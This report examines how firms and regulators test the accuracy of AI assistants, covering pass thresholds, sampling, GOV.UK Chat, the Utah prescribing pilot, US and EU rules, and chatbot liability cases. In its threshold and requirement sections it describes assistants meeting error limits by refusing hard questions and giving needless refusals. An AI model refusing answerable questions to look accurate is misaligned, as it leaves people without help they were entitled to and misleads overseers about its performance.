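If the bank keeps retesting a system that failed the short test, drawing another 299 questions each time, even a bad system will eventually pass by luck. The bank should fix the number of attempts in advance or add up the errors from all of them.

The threshold is easier to justify if it is based on the error rate of the staff or process that the assistant would replace. If call-centre staff misstate 2% of repayment charges, an assistant that misstates 1% is an improvement, and one that misstates 3% needs some other advantage. A fair comparison requires staff and assistant to answer the same questions, and graders not to know who wrote each answer. Staff errors also tend to differ from person to person, while one outdated price list can make the assistant give every customer the same wrong charge. The assistant can therefore carry a greater risk of a large, sudden failure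 even if its average error rate matches that of staff.

Claims that AI assistants outperform staff are sometimes made without comparing the two. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* quotes Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, as calling GOV.UK Chat "much more accurate than the human context". DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the government's record of the system, states that there is no comparable earlier process. Government Digital Service's account of the pilots compares the assistant with consumer AI tools but gives no error rate for staff.

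The threshold also has to limit how often the assistant declines to answer, or a developer could meet the error limits by making it refuse hard questions. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of questions within its scope, and 90% of its answers are accurate. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79% of those questions get an accurate answer, 12% get no answer and about 9% get an inaccurate one. The last two groups need to be treated separately because a person who gets no answer will look elsewhere but may act on a wrong one.

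### A sample requirement of 98%

arc42, a project that publishes templates and examples for software architects, offers a sample requirement for a customer-support assistant that answers questions about subjects such as billing. Each week, the firm tests at least 500 representative pairs of questions and answers, and retrieved passages must support at least 98% of the factual claims. Sampled answers must contain no unsupported claims about critical subjects, such as prices and legal terms. Every answer on subjects such as billing must link to an approved document, and before each release a test must show that the assistant declines when its search finds no sufficiently strong passage.

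arc42 gives no reason for these numbers, and they are less strict than they look. With four claims per answer, up to 8% of answers could contain an unsupported claim.

Chance also affects the weekly result. A system whose true rate of unsupported claims is exactly 2% would fail in nearly half of all weeks, and one with a rate of 2.5% would pass in about 9% of them. These figures assume that errors are independent. If unsupported claims tend to occur together, the weekly result is even less stable.

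If a firm reviews 500 answers and finds no critical errors, the critical error rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). arc42 doesn't give a size for the weekly sample, so a firm could comply by reading only 20 answers. Results from many weeks can add up to strong evidence, but only if the questions are new each week and the system stays the same.

| Part of the requirement | What it can miss | Repair |
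|---|---|---|
| 98% of claims supported | Answers with one bad claim, and chance variation | Limit the share of answers affected, and apply the limit to the top of the confidence interval |
| No critical unsupported claims in the sample | Rare errors | Set a sample size for each critical subject |
| A link in every factual answer | Links that don't support the claim | Check the cited passage |
| Declines when the search finds no strong passage | Needless refusals, and strong matches on the wrong subject | Add answerable questions and limit over-refusal |
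| Support from retrieved passages | Outdated documents and omissions | Grade a sample for accuracy and completeness |

The requirement's rule on records needs fewer changes. It covers the prompt, the answer, the citations, the model version, the search settings and an identifier for each source, but not the version of each document.

### Thresholds in real projects

Organisations publish their test results more readily than their pass marks. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the Government Digital Service's first trial of GOV.UK Chat fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK. Accuracy later rose from 76% to 90%, and the assistant launched in the government's app in May 2026. The Government Digital Service's account of its decision to widen access gives these results but no figure that the assistant had to reach. It explains that inaccurate answers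 often cover only some aspects of a question, but it doesn't show how many of them could have led someone to miss a payment or a deadline.

A pilot in the US state of Utah is more specific about sample sizes. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions there. The contract is Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It has three phases:

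1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription reaches a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

This is a sensible way to release a system, because doctors protect the early patients while evidence accumulates. But even if the first 250 cases contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2%. More than 160 drugs are permitted, so the first phase averages fewer than two patients per drug and could easily miss a problem with one drug. The agreement names measures such as how often the AI and doctors agree, but sets no figure that Doctronic has to reach.

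Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5 of every 100 cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

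Whether 91% agreement is good enough depends on how serious the disagreements are. Unnecessarily refusing a renewal is an inconvenience, while missing a drug interaction could be dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, states that Doctronic had graded the disagreements by medical risk and that none ranked above "minor-to-moderate". Such grades are the right kind of evidence for a severity limit, but they would be more convincing if the state had set the limit before seeing them.

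### What changes after release

Test results apply to the assistant as it was on the day it was tested. The supplier may then update or withdraw the model, the firm will change its documents, and customers will ask about new subjects. DSIT's October 2025 record names the exact version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that GOV.UK Chat used and describes constant monitoring for changes. GOV.UK Chat searched about 100,000 pages, a number that changed daily, and the index updated whenever an editor published or revised a page.

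Regression tests, run after each change, check that nothing has broken. One tool for this is Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation*, which runs one component of GOV.UK Chat on a set of user inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. When the mortgage bank changes its early repayment charge, it also has to update the expected answers, or the tests will mark answers that give the old charge as correct.

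Because both versions answer the same questions, the bank can compare them question by question, as Miller recommends. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one 32. If the bank treats these results as separate samples, the interval for the difference of 1.2 percentage points runs from −0.2 to +2.6, so the difference could be due to chance. But if both versions got the same 18 questions wrong, the update fixed two answers and broke 14. The interval for the paired difference is then 0.4 to 2.0 points, which is good evidence that the update made the assistant worse. Someone should also read the 14 new failures, since one of them might be critical.

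*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the Government Digital Service's rule that each change should improve at least one of six qualities, such as groundedness or completeness, without compromising the others. The rule prevents a team from raising accuracy by making the assistant refuse more questions. It also needs a margin for chance, because if a change had no real effect and the six scores moved up or down at random, at least one would fall 98% of the time. A firm should decide in advance how large a fall counts as compromising a quality, and set a smaller margin for critical errors.

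### Sampling live answers

Regression tests can't cover questions that nobody foresaw, so the bank also has to grade live answers. A random sample estimates the overall error rate. A risk-based sample finds more of the harmful errors because it favours riskier cases, such as questions about arrears, complaints or recently changed documents, and questions unlike any in the test set. The bank should report the two results separately or weight them when combining them.

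Utah's third phase combines both approaches. Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, a quarterly analysis covers all cases passed to doctors, and an LLM judge screens every patient interaction. The monthly sample alone would miss most rare faults. If Doctronic processed 2,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 5% of them, a fault affecting one renewal in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample.

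A firm can calculate how quickly its sampling would reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose the bank grades 500 random answers a week and normally finds about ten wrong. If it investigates whenever it finds 18 or more, it will have a false alarm less than once a year on average. If the error rate doubles to 4%, it has about a 70% chance of noticing in the first week. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

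The bank should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the assistant, wholly or for one subject.

| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed critical error | Send that subject to staff the same day and search the logs for similar answers |
| 18 or more errors in the weekly sample | Stop further changes, look for the cause and consider restoring the previous version |
| A failed regression test after a price change | Keep the affected questions with staff until the test passes |
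| Notice that the supplier will withdraw the model | Run the full release test on its replacement |

Restoring the previous version works only if the supplier still offers the old model, so the bank also needs enough staff to take over the most serious questions.

Utah's pilot shows why the triggers should include numbers. The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. According to News From The States, the state may change or cancel the programme if it misses its safety benchmarks. The agreement also lets the state's AI office or Doctronic end it at any time for any reason. But without a numerical benchmark, patients and doctors can't tell which results would lead the state to stop the pilot.

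### A live comparison at a credit union

Katerenchuk and colleagues tested a banking assistant in live use, which is rare. They compared 1,044 queries handled by the previous model at a large US credit union with 2,253 handled by their new model, FinRAG-12B, all between May and December 2025. Both models used the same search and documents, which makes the model itself a more plausible cause of any difference.

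| | Previous model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Users satisfied, overall | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Users satisfied, resolved queries | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Users satisfied, unresolved queries | 23.7% | 25.9% |

If the queries are treated as independent, the rise in resolution was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 10 percentage points. The rise in satisfaction was not statistically significant. Its interval ran from −2.5 to +9.3 points, so satisfaction may have fallen slightly, stayed the same or improved a good deal.

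The researchers sampled the queries at random, which makes each group representative of the queries its model handled. But they don't report assigning customers to the two models at random, so the groups may differ systematically in more than the model. If the previous model mostly ran in the summer and the new one in the autumn, for example, the new one might have received easier questions. The comparison can't rule this out because the paper doesn't give separate dates for the two models.

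A resolved query may also have been answered wrongly, and the live comparison didn't measure accuracy. The researchers describe the gain as seven more queries per 100 resolved without passing the customer to a person. If 3% of the previous model's resolved queries had wrong answers and 11% of the new model's did, both models would have correctly resolved about 75% of all queries, and the gain would disappear. Nothing in the paper suggests that the new model was that much worse.

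The satisfaction figures can't fill this gap, because customers may be happy with a wrong answer until they see the error on their bill. The ratings may also be unrepresentative. Ratings for all 3,297 queries would have given a margin of about ±3.6 points, but the published margin is ±5.9, so many customers probably left no rating. The overall satisfaction figures are consistent with the separate figures for resolved and unresolved queries only if roughly 87% of the previous model's ratings and 91% of the new model's came from resolved queries. Both shares are higher than the resolution rates, which suggests that customers with unresolved queries were less likely to leave a rating.

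A stronger trial would run both models during the same weeks and assign each customer to one of them at random. Specialists would then grade a sample of each model's resolved queries without knowing which model had written each answer. The credit union would compare the share of all queries that each model had resolved correctly.

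## What supervisors and courts expect a firm to show

Suppose the mortgage assistant tells a customer that repaying £30,000 will cost £200. The customer has already used this year's free allowance, so the bank charges £600. The customer wants the extra £400 back, and a supervisor wants to know how the bank tested the assistant. The kinds of text that apply determine what the bank has to show them.

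- Binding law creates duties. A regulator can penalise a firm that breaks them, and sometimes a customer can sue.
- Guidance describes good practice. Departing from it is not in itself a breach.
- Examiners' practice is what a supervisor's staff ask when they inspect a firm. It creates no duties, but the firm needs good answers.

### US guidance that leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance that US bank examiners had used to judge models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

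The exclusion covers a language model that writes answers, but perhaps not every part of an assistant. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether a passage supports a claim, is a non-generative model that produces a number. The guidance could therefore apply to a classifier used to check the language model's answers.

The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model management. They also expect a bank to use its ordinary risk management to set controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. A US bank therefore has no official method for testing its assistant and must be able to defend the one it chooses.

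The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, will follow "in the near future". Such a request collects comments but does not set rules.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. Following a presidential order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots.

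The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it fills part of the gap that the April guidance left. It creates no duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider.

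Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The same language model could therefore belong in different tiers depending on its job. The tiers below are invented.

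| Version of the mortgage assistant | What happens if it overlooks the used allowance | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for advisers | An adviser can correct the figure | Check a sample of drafts |
| Answers customers directly | A customer may repay on the strength of a wrong figure | Recalculate every charge before sending it |
| Makes the repayment itself | The money has left the account | A person approves each payment |

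Morrison Foerster says examiners may also consider factors such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data is. The rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A bank that reported only a 97% average could not show an examiner how the assistant performs for customers in arrears.

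The OCC also distinguishes a person who approves an output before anyone uses it ("in the loop") from one who watches the system and can step in ("on the loop"). The second role requires a practical ability to intervene. An employee who reads yesterday's chats can find errors only after they have reached customers.

The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six headings. One of these, assurance, covers evidence that the controls keep working, including testing, documentation, suppliers, and internal audit with independent challenge. For a bank, this means that people who did not build the assistant should also check that its controls work.

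*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. These are also aids to inspection. A state examiner may therefore ask a small state-chartered bank more detailed questions about its assistant than the bank could have predicted from the April guidance.

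### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires only "high-risk" AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

The article does not define accuracy or set a minimum level for it. A supplier could declare that "98% of claims are supported", which measures grounding, and a buyer could mistake this for the share of answers that are true and complete. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the article's legal terms with those of machine-learning research, because engineers can't test for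 a legal term until someone defines it in measurable terms.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended purpose. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess. Many customer-service assistants meet neither condition.

| Assistant | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
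| Explains early repayment charges | No | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Assesses whether a person can be trusted with a loan | Yes | Annex III lists creditworthiness |
| Sets a person's health insurance premium | Yes | Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Finds cases for a law firm | Usually no | Annex III covers tools for courts, but not ordinary legal research by lawyers |
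| Recommends a patient's treatment | Often | It may be a medical device that needs an outside assessment |

The mortgage assistant would be on the list, without any change to its software, if the bank started using it to decide which customers can afford a larger loan. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, human oversight has no effect on the classification under the draft, so a bank can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee review each credit decision. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that a supplier that advertises a general-purpose system for sensitive uses may still be subject to the rules even if its terms of service exclude those uses.

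An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Many papers still give the old date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that many of the technical standards and guidelines firms need are still unfinished.

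Under the European Union's amending law, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A new price list would hardly count as a significant design change, but a new language model might, and a lender would need legal advice before assuming otherwise. The rule also gives firms a reason to put off improvements, because an old assistant could stay outside Article 15 until its design changes significantly.

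Some duties still apply to assistants outside the high-risk class. Most of the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the rule that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers of text-generating systems that were on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

### Brokers, British firms, Singapore and medical products

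FINRA reminded US brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker is therefore as responsible for a chatbot's message as for an employee's. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. These suggestions create no new duties, but the supervision and communications rules they are based on are binding.

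The UK's FCA also relies on its existing rules, including a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas of the business. Someone at a bank must therefore be responsible for its assistant. The FCA runs a live-testing service too, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and set the level of testing, monitoring and change control according to the risk. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

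The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enforce device law against an assistant that counts as a medical device. Software that advises health professionals may be exempt if those professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exemption does not cover software that advises patients. The FDA can also approve in advance a maker's plan for changing its device, including how the maker will test each change. For drug companies, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes judging an AI model by its "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope in answering a particular question.

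### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Supervisors look at a firm's whole system of testing, while a court usually looks at one answer given to one customer. The best-known decision about a firm's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused.

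Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another.

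The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. It awarded damages of C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot predated ChatGPT, so it probably didn't use a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The mortgage customer who was told £200 could make much the same case.

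The decision is little guide to how a court would treat a firm that had tested its chatbot well. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its system, while Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A citation check would probably have caught the error, because the linked page contradicted the sentence containing the link.

Evidence of care mattered more directly in a later US case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that the journalist had not believed the claim. On negligence, OpenAI had offered expert evidence about its work to reduce errors, and Walters had offered none about what a careful company would have done differently. The case is only a rough guide for banks, since it was a defamation claim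 about a general-purpose chatbot that warned users about mistakes. A customer has much more reason to trust a bank's assistant about the bank's own charges.

Some legal claims can succeed even if the firm was careful. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Under German law, a claimant can get such an order without proving negligence.

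### Does a good test result show reasonable care?

The mortgage bank might reply to its customer that it tested the assistant thoroughly, that some errors are unavoidable and that it was therefore careful even though this answer was wrong. The argument has five premises:

1. The test covered the situations in which a wrong answer could foreseeably cause harm.
2. The graders were competent and free to report bad results.
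3. The results met a limit that the bank could justify by the harm an error does.
4. The assistant that answered the customer was, in every way that matters, the one the bank had tested.
5. The bank dealt with the faults it found, and no cheap precaution would have prevented this error.

If all five are true, the bank has a strong case. A duty of reasonable care doesn't require perfection, and a human adviser who follows sound procedures can also make a mistake without being negligent.

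Coverage is the easiest premise to attack, because the customer's own question shows which situation went wrong. If one question in 200 comes from a customer who has already used the allowance, a random test of 300 questions has a 22% chance of including no such customer (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The bank can fairly answer that no test covers everything, but the price list limits the allowance to 10% a year, so a competent tester should have thought of this case. The defence works better for an unusual combination of circumstances that nobody had reason to expect.

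Graders' independence depends on their power as much as on their job titles. The April guidance excludes generative AI, but its standard of "effective challenge" is useful here. It describes this as critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The agencies add that a validation's quality depends more on its rigour than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. An internal team can therefore be independent enough if it can delay a release, while an outside tester can fail the standard if the bank chooses the questions and can keep the results private.

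Passing a release threshold doesn't prove care either. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

Suppose the assistant meets a 1% limit but still gives 280 wrong charges a month, each off by £400. Software that recalculates every charge would cost £5,000 a month and stop 90% of these errors. It would prevent losses of about

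280 × 90% × £400 = £100,800

so a bank that did without it would look careless despite passing its own test. Courts in other countries weigh cost against risk less mechanically, but a bank should expect the same question. The answer is different if the only remedy is to have an adviser read every reply.

Changes after the test weaken the argument most when nobody has recorded them. If the supplier updated the model in June, a result from March is weak evidence about an answer in July. The bank can address this by rerunning its regression tests after each change. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes formalizes the same idea. The bank does not have to repeat every test each time, but it has to explain why an untested change could not have affected the answer.

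Testing can also produce evidence against the bank. If a report from March lists "ignores earlier repayments" as a known fault and the bank released the assistant anyway, the customer's lawyer will want that report. The bank is in the worst position when it has recorded a fault and done nothing about it. Avoiding tests for this reason would still be unwise, since Air Canada lost its case without any evidence that it had checked its chatbot.

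Proving reasonable care defeats only a claim of negligence. The bank may still have to pay if its contract entitles the customer to a £200 charge, or if a conduct rule forbids misleading statements whatever their cause. Good test results may still persuade a supervisor that the error was isolated. Refunding the £400 is often cheaper than arguing about care with the customer, and the bank can still make that argument to the supervisor.

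### Records that let an outsider repeat the test

A court or examiner can't assess any of the five premises from a slide that reads "97% accurate". An outsider needs enough material to rerun the test, or at least to regrade the old answers.

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Questions, criteria, their authors and the version of each rule | Whether the test covered the customer's situation |
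| Exact model version, settings, instructions and search configuration | Whether the bank tested the system it released |
| A dated copy of the source documents | Whether the expected answers were right on the day |
| Every answer, with the passages the search returned | Whether the grades are fair |
| The judge's model and instructions, and human grades before discussion | How often graders erred or disagreed |
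| Release limits, with the date someone set them | Whether the bank chose the limit after seeing the results |
| Later changes, known faults and decisions about them | Whether the results still applied, and what the bank did |

The EU AI Act challenge is a good example of such records. For each question, Virgolin and colleagues kept the criteria, the expected references, the author's name and any notes. They published the code, the judge's instructions and the fixed conversation from the harder mode. They also give the judge's temperature, 0.1, which keeps its verdicts from varying much. But they withhold the name of one baseline, so nobody outside can repeat its results.

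A repeated test rarely gives identical results, because a language model may word its answer differently each time. If the bank first found 12 errors in 400 answers, finding 16 in a rerun could be due to chance, but finding 40 would suggest that something has changed. If the supplier withdraws the model, the bank may be unable to rerun the test. The stored answers and passages are then the most valuable part of the file, because a new specialist can still grade them. If the bank masks names and account numbers, it should keep the facts that affect the answer, such as the balance.

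Suppliers hold some of the records. The April guidance treats validating a vendor's product and continuing to monitor it as good practice, even though the vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. For high-risk systems, the amended EU law requires the provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A bank whose assistant is not high-risk can ask for similar terms, but it has to do so before signing, while it still has some bargaining power.

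A bank can show its held-out test questions to an examiner in confidence and publish only its method, sample sizes and error rates by severity, so that developers don't see the questions.

### Should regulators set a number?

None of these authorities has set a maximum error rate for all assistants, and they have good reasons not to. The US agencies argue that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another with different risks. The OCC expects its framework to change with the technology, and a limit set for today's models could soon be too lenient or pointless. Singapore's testing guidelines also leave thresholds to each organisation.

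The same mortgage reply can have a support rate of 50% or 75% depending on how the tester splits it into claims, so a law that required a rate of 95% would reward whichever method produced the higher score. Firms might also stop improving once they had passed.

Firms complain that flexibility leaves them unsure what supervisors expect. An article in American Banker accepts that the old guidance suited language models poorly and had slowed their careful use. But it objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it, while examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors. It also notes that the US Government Accountability Office had classed the 2011 guidance as a rule for congressional review, although the agencies had called it guidance. Banks may therefore doubt that a text is optional just because it is labelled that way. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee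 raised a similar concern in January 2026 and urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI.

Uncertainty hurts small banks most, because they can't easily afford lawyers and statisticians to design a defensible test. It can also make a cautious firm give up a useful assistant while a careless one goes ahead. The OCC's framework, published after the article, addresses part of the complaint by listing what examiners may look at, but a bank still can't tell from it how many questions are enough. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less concerned. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

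Regulators could resolve much of the dispute by standardising the measurement and leaving most of the limits to firms. They could define a supported claim and a critical error, require a confidence interval, and ask each firm to set its limits before testing and explain them. Article 15 does part of this by combining declared accuracy levels with an instruction to develop methods of measurement. Fixed limits would then make sense for a few narrow errors that everyone can count in the same way, such as quoting a charge that doesn't match the bank's billing system. A regulator could reasonably demand near-perfect accuracy on quoted charges without deciding how good a whole assistant has to be.
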